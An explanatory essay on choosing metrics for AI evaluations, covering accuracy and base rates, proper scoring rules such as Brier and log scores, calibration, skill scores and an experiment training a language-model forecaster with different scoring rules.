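# Choosing metrics for AI evaluations, and where a single metric misleads about usefulness

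## What a metric stands in for, and how to start choosing one

An evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) system tests what the system can do, or how well it does a job that someone wants done. Most evaluations produce a number, and a metric is the rule for getting that number from the system's outputs and whatever the evaluator checks them against. Examples are the percentage of questions answered correctly and the average number of minutes a programmer saves. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a metric and a procedure for running them, so that people can compare systems.

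Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) note in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 100 critical studies, that benchmarks play a central part in marketing new models and that the European Union's AI Act relies on them to classify general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. They say benchmarks are popular because they are fairly cheap and quick to run, so a developer can use one repeatedly while building a model to see whether each change helped.

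But buyers and users want usefulness, which is the improvement in their decisions or results that comes from having the system's output. Usefulness is slow and expensive to measure, so evaluators usually measure a proxy, an easier-to-measure quantity that stands in for the one that matters. Nearly every metric is a proxy for something, and the difficulty is knowing how good a proxy it is.

### From the thing wanted to the number

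An evaluator makes several choices to get from the benefit someone wants, a better decision or result, to a score. They name a quality that should bring about the benefit, find a task that should call on that quality, and pick a metric for the task. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) break down a well-known benchmark called GSM8K in this way. The quality is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match, which gives credit only for an answer identical to the one in the key.

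*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a similar sequence, which it takes from Hanna Wallach and colleagues. The sequence runs from a loose background concept to an explicit definition, then to an instrument built to that definition, and finally to the measurements the instrument produces. These steps depend on what social scientists call construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality it claims to measure. Even a test with high construct validity can measure a different quality from the one the user needs.

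Suppose a hospital wants software to draft consultation notes. It could pick the model that scores best on medical exam questions, and those scores might be a sound measure of medical knowledge. But medical knowledge does not ensure the benefit the hospital wants, which is well-drafted notes. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), guidance from Singapore AISI, the country's AI safety institute, recommends testing such a system on summaries of clinicians' conversations with patients instead.

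The link from quality to task can also fail. One item in BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and then asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage gives no way of knowing. A biased model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons badly. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. On average, the ranking by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Some of that gap may come from general ability, which raises scores on many benchmarks and which the analysis does not control for. The result is still a concern because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias score that companies publish with a new commercial model.

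Desai and colleagues found a case in their own data where the step from task to number failed. They checked their rankings against those of HELM, an earlier large benchmarking project. On four benchmarks where models wrote their answers freely and the scorer looked for an exact match, the two sets of scores had an average correlation of only 0.25, compared with 0.74 on the ten other shared benchmarks. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order of models, and 0 would mean no relation. HELM had shown the models worked examples before each question and the new study had not, so the answers came out in different formats, which probably explains the low correlation.

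### A tool that is right 96% of the time

A familiar metric can be worthless even when the task is sensible and the labels are correct. Suppose a researcher is preparing a systematic review, a study that gathers all the evidence on a question. Her database search returns 1,000 papers, of which 40 are relevant. She uses a screening tool that is supposed to reject irrelevant papers based on their titles and abstracts, but it is broken and rejects everything. Its accuracy is 96%, because it is right about the 960 irrelevant papers, yet it misses all 40 relevant ones.

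Four counts make the trouble visible. A hit is a relevant paper that the tool flags, and a miss is a relevant paper that it rejects. A false alarm is an irrelevant paper that it flags. The rest are correct rejections. Compare the broken tool with an imperfect but working one (the figures are invented):

| | Rejects everything | Working tool |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 0 | 36 |
| Misses | 40 | 4 |
| False alarms | 0 | 100 |
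| Correct rejections | 960 | 860 |
| Accuracy | 96.0% | 89.6% |

With the working tool, the researcher reads 136 papers instead of 1,000 and finds 36 of the 40 she needs. Yet its accuracy is lower than the broken tool's. Accuracy is hits plus correct rejections, divided by all cases, so each correct rejection counts as much as each hit, and here there are 24 irrelevant papers for every relevant one. The base rate is the share of cases in which the thing sought is present, here 4%. A tool that always answers "no" has an accuracy of one minus the base rate, whatever its subject.

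A base rate of 4% is realistic. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* covers five reviews, in which the share of eligible studies ranged from 0.5% (20 of 3,966) to 14% (70 of 485). In the review with the lowest share, rejecting every study would be 99.5% accurate.

The base rate also affects how likely a flagged paper is to be relevant. About one in four of the papers that the working tool flags is relevant. If only 5 papers in 1,000 were relevant, and the tool's error rates stayed the same, that would fall to about one in 24. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* reports this effect in real models. When the researchers moved from a balanced development set to 119,695 abstracts in their natural proportions, the share of flagged abstracts that were relevant dropped sharply, to between 0.4% and 9.6% depending on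 the model. GPT-4o still caught about 90% of the relevant abstracts. Those models are old now, but the same arithmetic applies to newer ones.

Meteorologists met this problem with the tornado forecasts that Sergeant John Finley began issuing in March 1884, twice a day for eighteen regions of the United States. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, lists 28 hits, 23 misses, 72 false alarms and 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado, so 96.6% of his forecasts were correct. A critic pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been 98.2% correct. That forecast would have scored higher, but it would have missed every tornado, while Finley predicted more than half of them.

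NOAA, the US weather service's parent agency, records that General William Hazen ended the tornado forecasts in 1887 because he believed they would eventually do more harm than the tornadoes. No accuracy figure could have settled whether he was right.

### Questions to settle before any formula

Hazen's reason, sound or not, concerned what people would do with a forecast, and the choice of a metric should also start with what people will do with the result. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to decide the purpose of an evaluation before they develop or run it, then define what they are measuring, and only then ask whether the test measures it. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from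 the US standards agency NIST, likewise bases each assessment on an organisation's own objectives.

Choosing a metric starts with asking who will act on the output. Someone writing a systematic review needs every relevant study, while a journalist may want only three good papers, quickly. The same screening tool could suit one and fail the other, and a single score cannot show both results.

A system's usefulness also depends on what the person would do without it. If the researcher would otherwise read all 1,000 papers, the working tool saves her from reading 864 of them but misses four relevant ones. If she already has a keyword filter that leaves 150 papers, 38 of them relevant, the tool adds very little, even though its accuracy is the same in both cases. When nobody can say what score would be good enough, Singapore AISI suggests comparing the system with earlier versions, similar systems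 or human performance.

Different errors are rarely equally bad. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* reports that reviewers generally consider missing a relevant paper worse than including an irrelevant one. A metric can account for this difference. Some failures may be unacceptable however high the average score, and for those a list of forbidden outcomes is more useful than a percentage.

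The choice of metric also depends on whether the evaluator can find out what the right answer was. An evaluator can check today's weather forecast against tomorrow's weather. With the screening tool, the researcher reads the papers it flagged and discovers the false alarms, but nobody reads the rejected papers, so the misses stay hidden unless somebody checks a sample by hand. An essay or a strategy memo may have no single right version, so the evaluator has to rely on somebody's judgement.

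The remaining question is what kind of thing the output is. It narrows the choice of metric roughly as follows.

| Kind of output | What the evaluator can check it against | Family of metrics |
|---|---|---|
| A probability | What then happened | Proper scoring rules, which give the best expected score for stating one's true probability |
| A yes-or-no decision or a category | Known labels | Counts of hits, misses and false alarms, and ratios of them |
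| A short answer | An answer key | Exact match, or partial credit |
| A text | A reference text, a list of criteria, or readers' opinions | Similarity to the reference, marks against the criteria, or comparisons of two texts |
| A piece of work, such as a program or an updated file | Tests, or the final state of the file | Share of tests passed or stages completed, and cost per successful task |

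Labels and short answers take far less effort to score than texts and finished work, so evaluators tend to favour them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automating scoring can prioritise what a machine can mark over what evaluators really want to measure. It asks them to check automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample. NIST concedes that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective, but considers them particularly useful to organisations short of time or expertise. That seems a good reason to use them to narrow down the candidates, but it is a weaker reason to rely on them for the final choice.

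### A scorecard for blind children

Microsoft's *Assessing AI system performance* describes a team that worked through these questions for the PeopleLens, smart glasses for children born blind. The glasses locate and recognise people nearby and speak their names through spatial audio, so the wearer can work out who is where.

The scores of the team's two components gave little idea of how well they would work together. One was a state-of-the-art model for locating people in an image, and the other was a face recogniser that had previously scored above 90% accuracy. When the team combined them and tested them on realistic recordings, in which people did not always face the camera, the system recognised 10% of the people.

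The team then drew up a scorecard of ten metrics, two of which proved the most valuable. Time-to-first-identification measures the time between a person appearing in the camera's view and the wearer hearing that person's name. It reflects what the children stood to gain, the chance to say hello first. The other metric counted false identifications lasting three or more frames in a row. The system corrected isolated mistakes by itself, so per-frame accuracy would have penalised errors that did the wearer little harm.

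Microsoft also found that false alarms did more harm than misses, the reverse of paper screening. After a miss, the wearer often learned that the glasses were pointing at somebody's chest, looked up, and got the name. False alarms about people who had already left confused the children. A general-purpose benchmark could not have shown which error was worse. The evidence is the developers' own account of one product, and it includes no measurement of whether the children greeted more people, so the two favoured metrics are still proxies, though much closer ones.

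### How benchmark designers choose

Most designers of language-model benchmarks have no particular user to watch. Bean and colleagues examined what they do instead. They started with 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening with a language model removed the plainly unsuitable ones. Then 29 expert reviewers read the remaining 522 and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. For each benchmark, a reviewer answered a fixed set of questions about the quality being tested, the task, the metric and the claims.

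Most of the benchmarks (81.3%) used exact match at least in part, and 40.7% used no other metric. Models graded answers in 17.1% of the benchmarks, and people gave ratings in 13.0%. Yet 46.4% asked for free-form responses, so a fair number must have scored open answers by some mechanical rule. That may be appropriate for program code, which tests can check, but it is harder to defend for prose.

Only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Suppose one model gets 80% of 500 questions right and another gets 82%. If each had faced its own random draw of questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.5 percentage points, so the two-point gap could easily be luck, and readers couldn't tell this from a leaderboard without error bars.

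Designers defined the quality they were testing in 78.2% of the articles, but about half of those definitions were contested. 53.4% of the articles gave some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

These figures are uncertain. A second reviewer repeated the work on 46 articles, and agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is only moderate. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. *The Benchmark Trap* cites the review to support its conclusion that many benchmarks are largely useless, but that conclusion goes too far. Missing evidence of validity is a reason to doubt a score, but some benchmarks do well when researchers examine their validity. For example, Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid for grade-school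 mathematics, and object mainly when people treat it as a test of logical reasoning in general.

They make eight recommendations to benchmark designers. Designers should define the quality they want to measure, measure only that quality, sample tasks that represent it, and acknowledge the limits of any dataset they reuse. They should prepare for contamination, which occurs when test questions end up in training data. They should also compare models with statistical methods, study the errors that models make, and argue openly for the benchmark's validity. The second recommendation, to measure only the intended quality, is the most immediately useful for choosing a metric. For instance, if a benchmark requires a particular output format, the designer should test separately whether models can produce that format, so as not to mistake a formatting error for a reasoning failure.

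How widely people will use a score also matters. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it is meant to measure once people make it a target. A metric that a team uses privately can therefore be cruder than one that companies will compete on.

The metric can even matter more than the subject of the test. Desai and colleagues examined what makes two benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension or refusal (declining harmful requests) rank models alike. A shared score format predicted similarity about twice as strongly as a shared concept, with regression weights of 0.275 and 0.138. Refusal benchmarks tend to use model graders, so the effects of format and concept are hard to separate completely. SGBench separates them fairly well because it includes a refusal test in multiple-choice form. That test ranked models similarly to other multiple-choice benchmarks, whatever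 their subject, and not to the model-graded refusal tests.

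## Scoring probabilities with proper scoring rules

When a system outputs a probability, a single outcome rarely shows whether that probability was right. A system can give a 70% chance of rain for a day that stays dry and still have made a good forecast. An evaluator therefore has to collect many forecasts, score each one against what happened, and average the scores. A scoring rule is the function that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a score. Some natural scoring rules are seriously flawed because a forecaster can improve its expected score by reporting a probability other than its actual estimate.

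Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability q and states probability p. A scoring rule is proper if, for every q, stating p = q gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other p gives a worse one. These definitions apply to events that either happen or do not. Quantities such as tomorrow's temperature need related rules, which weather forecasters use.

### Squared error, absolute error and accuracy

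The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The event happens with chance q, and the forecaster then loses (1 − p)². Otherwise the forecaster loses p². The expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Multiplying out both sides shows that they are equal. The forecast doesn't affect q(1 − q), which reflects how uncertain the event is. The other term, (p − q)², is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

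Absolute error rewards forecasters for overstating their confidence. A forecaster who reports probability p loses 1 − p if the event happens and p if it does not. If the forecaster believes the probability is q, the expected loss is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p. This is a straight line in p, so the expected loss is lowest at p = 1 when q is above 0.5 and at p = 0 when q is below 0.5. The table gives the expected losses when q is 0.7, with the error rate (one minus accuracy) for comparison.

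| Stated probability | Brier loss | Absolute error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 (honest) | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If an event has a probability of 0.7, forecasting 1 instead of 0.7 raises the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.30 but lowers the expected absolute error from 0.42 to 0.30. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005) show in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* that the square is the only power of the difference between forecast and outcome that gives a proper rule.

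Benjamin Levinstein's *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (2017) gives an example in which absolute error rewards an absurd forecast. Someone will draw a ball at random from an urn containing one red, one green and one blue ball. A forecaster who gives each colour a chance of one third has a total absolute error of 4/3, whichever ball is drawn. A forecaster who gives every colour a chance of zero has a total of 1. With squared error the totals are 2/3 and 1, so the sensible forecast has the lower error.

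Accuracy has a milder flaw in that it treats any probability of at least 50% as a "yes" and anything lower as a "no". A forecaster who believes 70% therefore has the same expected error rate whether it reports 60%, 70% or 100%. Accuracy is proper because reporting the honest probability is never worse than the alternatives, but it is not strictly proper because doing so is often no better. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, accept accuracy as a sanity check on yes-or-no forecasts but never as the main metric. That seems right, especially for rare events, where forecasts of 1% and 40% would count as the same answer.

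### What a surprise costs

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is 0 for a forecaster who was certain and right, and negative otherwise. Reversing the sign gives the log loss, for which lower is better, as with the Brier score. The expected log loss is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope in p is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q. The expected loss is therefore lowest only at p = q, so this rule is strictly proper too.

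Log loss and Brier loss differ most when an event happens that the forecaster thought very unlikely. If the forecaster gave the event a 0.1% chance instead of 1%, the log loss rises from 4.6 to 6.9, but the Brier loss rises only from 0.980 to 0.998. The Brier loss cannot exceed 1, while the log loss has no upper limit and is infinite if the forecaster gave the event a 0% chance.

One answer that gives the actual outcome a probability near zero can ruin the average log score of an otherwise excellent forecaster. Some evaluators prevent this by raising every probability below a floor, say 0.1%, to that floor. The score then can't distinguish between forecasts below the floor, so it is no longer strictly proper there. A flood engineer might still prefer the log score, because the difference between a 1 in 100 chance and a 1 in 1,000 chance matters enormously to her.

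### Whose decisions the score counts

The engineer's preference is an instance of a general result about proper scoring rules. Suppose a farmer has to decide whether to cover her crop when the chance of frost is q. If she covers it and no frost comes, she wastes c. If she leaves it uncovered and frost comes, she loses 1 − c. (The two costs can always be rescaled to add up to 1.) Her expected cost is (1 − q)c if she covers the crop and q(1 − c) if she doesn't, so she should cover it when q is at least c. A farmer with cheap covers and a valuable crop might have a threshold of 5%, while her neighbour's might be 60%.

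Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, gave a way to compare forecasters that includes every proper scoring rule and every simple two-choice decision as special cases. Buja and colleagues explain that a proper score is therefore a weighted average of the losses of people like these farmers, who all act on the same forecasts but have different thresholds. Proper scoring rules differ only in how much weight they give each threshold.

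The Brier score gives every threshold equal weight. Suppose the forecast probability of frost is p, and someone with threshold c covers the crop only if p is above c. If frost comes, everyone with a threshold above p left the crop uncovered and lost 1 − c. Adding up those losses over all thresholds from p to 1 gives (1 − p)²/2. If no frost comes, everyone with a threshold below p covered the crop unnecessarily and lost c, which adds up to p²/2. Both totals are half the Brier score.

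The log score gives threshold c a weight of 1 / (c(1 − c)), which is 4 at 50% and about 101 at 1%. It therefore counts people who act on a 1% risk about 25 times as much as people who act at even odds. Accuracy puts all its weight on the 50% threshold.

These weights can reverse a ranking. In an invented example, two forecasters face equal numbers of rare events (true chance 1%) and even-odds events (true chance 50%), and each is slightly wrong about one kind.

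| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Says for the rare events | 0.1% | 1% |
| Says for the even-odds events | 50% | 55% |
| Average Brier loss above an honest forecaster's | 0.00004 | 0.00125 |
| Average log loss above an honest forecaster's | 0.0070 | 0.0025 |

Forecaster A is much better by the Brier score, but Forecaster B is clearly better by the log score. Both scores are valid, and which forecaster is more useful depends on who will use the forecasts. Forecaster A misleads people whose threshold for taking precautions is between 0.1% and 1%, so they don't take precautions when they should. Forecaster B misleads people whose threshold is between 50% and 55%.

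Levinstein likewise concludes that the right scoring rule for an individual reflects the decisions she expects to face. For example, someone who thinks rain has a 30% chance may use that belief to decide about an umbrella, a walk or a bet, and does not yet know which. Conversely, Foster and Hart (2026) note in *Proper Calibeating* that any decision based on a forecast generates a proper scoring rule. The score is the loss from taking the action that looked best given the forecast.

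An evaluator who knows the users' threshold could measure their losses at that threshold directly. More often the costs are uncertain or the users differ, so it is safer to average over a plausible range of thresholds. Buja and colleagues describe a family of rules for this, whose weight at threshold c is proportional to c^(α − 1) × (1 − c)^(β − 1). By choosing α and β, the evaluator can concentrate the weight around any threshold. Setting both to 1 gives the Brier score, and setting both to 0 gives the log score. They warn that fitting a simple model with the log score can leave it performing poorly at thresholds near both 0 and 1, because the score weights both extremes heavily. These rules assume a choice between two actions whose costs do not change from case to case, which fits frost covers better than it fits a central bank setting interest rates.

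### Calibration and the papal conclave

A proper score combines calibration and discrimination, which people often want to see separately. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 20% of the events given a 20% chance should happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. A forecaster who always states the base rate can have perfect calibration but no discrimination.

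In 1973 Allan Murphy published a way of splitting the Brier score that makes this visible. Group together all the forecasts that state the same probability. Then

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened, averaged over all forecasts. Despite the name, it is an error, so lower is better. Resolution is the squared gap between each group's observed share and the overall base rate, averaged the same way. It is high when the forecaster has sorted likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate. It depends only on the questions, which is one reason average Brier scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare.

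Many papers also report expected calibration error. To compute it, an evaluator sorts the forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%. For each bin, the evaluator calculates the absolute difference between the average stated probability and the share of events that happened. The expected calibration error is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin.

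Paleka and colleagues show how a good forecaster can score poorly on calibration. In their example, two forecasters estimate the probability that each of 100 cardinals in a conclave will become pope. One gives every cardinal 1%. The other gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. (The second set adds up to 97.5%, which hardly affects the example.) The scores are as follows.

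| | 1% for everyone | Five front-runners |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.0098 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.0005 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.0019 |
| Uncertainty | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Brier score | 0.0099 | 0.0085 |
| Log loss | 0.056 | 0.032 |

Suppose two forecasters predict which of 100 contestants will win. The first gives every contestant a 1% chance, while the second gives five front-runners 10% each and splits the remaining 50% evenly among the other 95. One of the front-runners wins. The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone tell the contestants apart. The second has a worse calibration error, because 20% of the front-runners won against a forecast of 10%, and none of the others won. The second forecast was still clearly more useful, and it gets a better Brier score and log loss. If an outsider had won instead, the second forecaster's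 Brier score would have been 0.0104, slightly worse than the first's 0.0099.

The calibration error is partly due to scoring only one conclave. Five front-runners can include one winner or none, so their observed frequency must be 20% or 0%, and a forecast of 10% for each cannot match it. Over many conclaves, one of the five might win half the time, which would match the forecast and shrink the error. Small samples therefore put forecasters who use a range of probabilities at a disadvantage, even when their probabilities are right.

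Expected calibration error also depends on the choice of bins. The figure of 0.0098 comes from treating 0.5% and 10% as separate groups. A single bin from 0 to 10% inclusive would contain all 100 forecasts. Their average is 0.975% and the observed share is 1%, so the error would drop to 0.00025, about a fortieth as large. A small difference in expected calibration error is hard to trust unless it holds under several choices of bins.

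Calibration still matters to anyone who acts on forecasts as they stand. Foster and Hart prove that the calibration part of a score equals the user's regret, which is how much better the user could have done by replacing each stated probability with the frequency that followed it. They also prove that if a forecasting method's calibration error goes to zero under the Brier score, it does so under every other bounded proper rule, which excludes the log score because it is unbounded. The other part of the score, which measures how informative the forecasts are, has no such guarantee. They construct two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one of which does at least as well as the other under the Brier score but worse under the spherical score, which is also proper. An evaluator can therefore check whether forecasts are calibrated without first deciding who will use them, but cannot always say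 which of two calibrated forecasters is more informative.

One advantage of a single proper score over separate figures for calibration and discrimination is that it sets the trade-off between them. It adds up the losses that poor calibration and poor discrimination cause for the decision-makers it represents. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration. Calibration helps show what went wrong, but it should not be used to choose the best forecaster.

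### When the records are wrong

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the true probability of the outcome the evaluator records, which may differ from what happened. Suppose the evaluator records 2% of outcomes wrongly, at random. An event with a true chance of 0.1% then has about a 2.1% chance of being recorded as having happened. A forecaster who states the event's true chance of 0.1% has an expected log loss of 0.146, while one who states 2.1% has an expected log loss of 0.102. The expected Brier losses are much closer, at 0.0209 and 0.0205, but the forecaster who allows for recording errors still scores better.

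Paleka and colleagues prove that when an evaluator sometimes records the wrong outcome, the log score can reward forecasters for avoiding extreme probabilities. They assume that true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the evaluator flips each outcome with probability η. A forecaster who reports the true chances then has an average log loss of 1/2 + η. The forecaster can reduce this loss by raising every probability below a limit t to t and lowering every probability above 1 − t to 1 − t. The best limit is t = 2η / (1 + 2η). With an error rate of 5%, the limit is about 9%, and the average loss falls from 0.550 to 0.545. The gain is small because few of these events are nearly certain or nearly impossible. It would be larger on a set of questions mostly about unlikely events.

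Error rates of this size occur in practice. When Paleka and other researchers used a search-based system to resolve forecasting questions automatically, between 1% and 5% of the answers were wrong. The betting site Polymarket has also settled some questions mistakenly or controversially. So before an evaluator concludes from a log score that a system is overconfident, it is worth checking by hand the surprising outcomes that were penalized most. A random sample of the other outcomes needs checking too, since errors in the recorded outcomes can also make a forecaster look better than it is.

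Forecasters can also game a proper rule when the records are perfect. The rule guarantees that honest probabilities give the best expected score, but someone who only cares about finishing first in a contest may do better by gambling on probabilities they don't believe.

### One model trained with five proper rules

Under every strictly proper rule, a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting the probabilities it believes. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested whether it still matters which of these rules a developer uses to train a forecaster. They trained one language model five times, each time with a different rule as its reward.

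The model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The researchers built 8,041 yes-or-no questions from news events between July 2024 and January 2026, such as whether a named candidate would win Portugal's presidential runoff. They used 7,076 for training and kept 965 for testing. For each question the model received summaries of news from before a cutoff date, reasoned in writing, and gave a probability. A separate system then recorded the outcome from later news.

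In training, the model answered each question eight times, and the scoring rule gave each answer a reward. Answers that scored above the average of the eight became more likely, and the others became less likely. The researchers left out two common adjustments, rescaling the rewards within each group of answers and penalizing the model for drifting from its original version. Either could have changed the incentives that the scoring rule creates.

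Three of the five rewards were the log, Brier and spherical scores. The spherical score is the probability given to the actual outcome divided by √(p² + (1 − p)²). The other two came from the family that Buja and colleagues describe. Beta(2,8) gives most weight to decision-makers with low thresholds, and Beta(8,8) gives most weight to those with thresholds near 50%.

The researchers asked each trained model every test question five times and pooled the answers. In the table, AUC is the chance that the model gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that did not, so it measures only discrimination. Higher is better for AUC and the log score, and lower is better for the other two columns.

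| Training reward | Log score | Brier score | Expected calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | −0.5132 | 0.1653 | 0.0434 | 0.7407 |
| Brier | −0.5185 | 0.1648 | 0.0568 | 0.7511 |
| Spherical | −0.5273 | 0.1680 | 0.0538 | 0.7353 |
| Beta(2,8) | −0.5223 | 0.1677 | 0.0449 | 0.7372 |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.5536 | 0.1731 | 0.0954 | 0.7366 |
| None (original model) | −0.5585 | 0.1861 | 0.1099 | 0.7248 |

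All five trained models had better Brier scores than the original. The improvement was 0.0213 for the model trained with the Brier score (95% confidence interval 0.0118 to 0.0314) and 0.0130 for the one trained with Beta(8,8) (0.0013 to 0.0258). A model that always answered 28.5%, the share of test events that happened, would have scored 0.204.

The order among the trained models is much less certain. The models trained with the Brier score and the log score each do best on the score they were trained with, but their Brier scores differ by only 0.0005. When the researchers used one answer per question instead of five, the model trained with Beta(2,8) had the best Brier score, log score and calibration error.

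The researchers repeated the log and Brier training three times each with different random seeds. This time the models trained with the log score had the better Brier score on average, 0.1651 against 0.1662. Scores for the Brier-trained models ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, a spread wider than the difference between the two averages. The other three rewards had only one seed each.

Training a model with a scoring rule did not reliably produce the best score on that rule. In the pooled results, the model trained with the spherical score came third of all the models on that score, and the model trained with Beta(2,8) came third on Beta(2,8). The model trained with Beta(8,8) came last of the five trained models on Beta(8,8).

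The models differed more clearly in the kinds of error they made. The researchers used a statistical model that divides an improvement in the Brier score into three sources: less bias, more information and less noise. Less bias means that a forecaster's probabilities are less consistently too high or too low. More information means that they vary more closely with what happens. Less noise means that they vary less for reasons unrelated to the outcome. The table gives each source's contribution as a percentage of the original model's estimated Brier score. A negative number means that the models got worse in that respect.

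| Training reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.06 | 1.29 | 2.60 | 9.95 |
| Brier | 5.75 | 3.70 | 0.44 | 9.89 |
| Spherical | 6.35 | 2.16 | −0.38 | 8.13 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.63 | 1.90 | 0.36 | 8.89 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.73 | 3.68 | −1.57 | 5.84 |

Correcting bias was the largest source of improvement for every reward. Beyond that, the log reward mainly reduced noise and the Brier reward added information, though their total improvements were almost the same. This difference held across the three seeds, unlike the ranking by average score. It would matter in use because a person can average out noise by asking a model the same question several times, but not when acting on a single answer. The percentages are estimates based on assumptions about how forecasts vary, and the totals differ from the observed improvements by roughly one to two points.

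The experiment was also limited to one model, one set of questions and one group of training settings, which the researchers did not tune for each reward. Average answer length ranged from 363 tokens (words or pieces of words) with the spherical score to 2,692 with Beta(8,8), so the training runs used different amounts of computing. Three of the five authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, a forecasting company whose proprietary software built the questions. They therefore have a stake in showing that training improves forecasts, but no obvious stake in which scoring rule does best.

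These results are consistent with the mathematics of propriety. Under a proper rule, a forecaster who knows the true chance gets the best expected score by stating it. That guarantee does not cover the mistakes of a model that is still learning to estimate the chance from limited data, and the models here differed in those mistakes. Every reward in the experiment was strictly proper, so it also cannot show how much propriety itself contributed. Training a sixth model with absolute error would have helped to answer that.

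In the paper's appendix, the model trained with Beta(8,8) scored better than the original under Beta(8,8), which gives more weight to people whose thresholds are near 50% (−0.1113 against −0.1297, where closer to zero is better). It scored slightly worse than the original under Beta(2,8), which gives more weight to people who act on smaller risks (−0.1093 against −0.1067). That comparison has one seed and no confidence interval, so the deterioration could be chance, although the threshold result would lead one to expect it. A developer who looked only at the Brier score would have seen an improvement.

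## Skill scores and the choice of baseline

A Brier score of 0.07 can be impressive or feeble, depending on how predictable the events were. Where it rains on 10% of days, someone who says 10% every morning has an expected Brier score of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 without looking out of the window. For a question as open as a coin flip, always saying 50% scores 0.25. Constant forecasts like these can serve as baselines, the simple or existing alternatives against which an evaluator compares a system. A skill score is the share of the baseline's error that the system removes:

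skill = 1 − (system's score / baseline's score).

A perfect system has a skill score of 1, one that matches the baseline has a score of 0, and one that does worse than the baseline has a negative score.

| | Rain, 10% base rate | Coin-flip questions |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline's Brier score | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| System's Brier score | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Error removed | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Skill | 0.22 | 0.20 |

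The two systems have about the same skill, although the rain system looks nearly three times as accurate by Brier score alone. Most of that difference comes from the dry climate.

Systems with equal skill scores can still differ in how much they help. If people like the farmers with frost covers have evenly spread thresholds, their average loss is half the Brier score multiplied by the combined cost of a needless precaution and of being caught unprepared. If that combined cost is $1,000, the rain system saves them an average of $10 per decision compared with acting on the base rate, and the coin-flip system saves them $25. The skill score does not show this difference because, as a ratio, it discards the size of the baseline's error.

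### Averages over mixed questions

Most forecasting benchmarks mix open questions with near-certain ones. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 questions at a 50% base rate and 50 at a 5% base rate. One forecaster predicts the 5% questions perfectly but knows nothing about the 50% questions. Another lowers the Brier score on the 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15 but knows nothing about the 5% questions.

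| | Rare events | Coin flips | Average Brier score | Skill from the average scores | Average of the two skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates only | 0.0475 | 0.25 | 0.149 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect on rare events | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Better on coin flips | 0.0475 | 0.15 | 0.099 | 0.34 | 0.20 |

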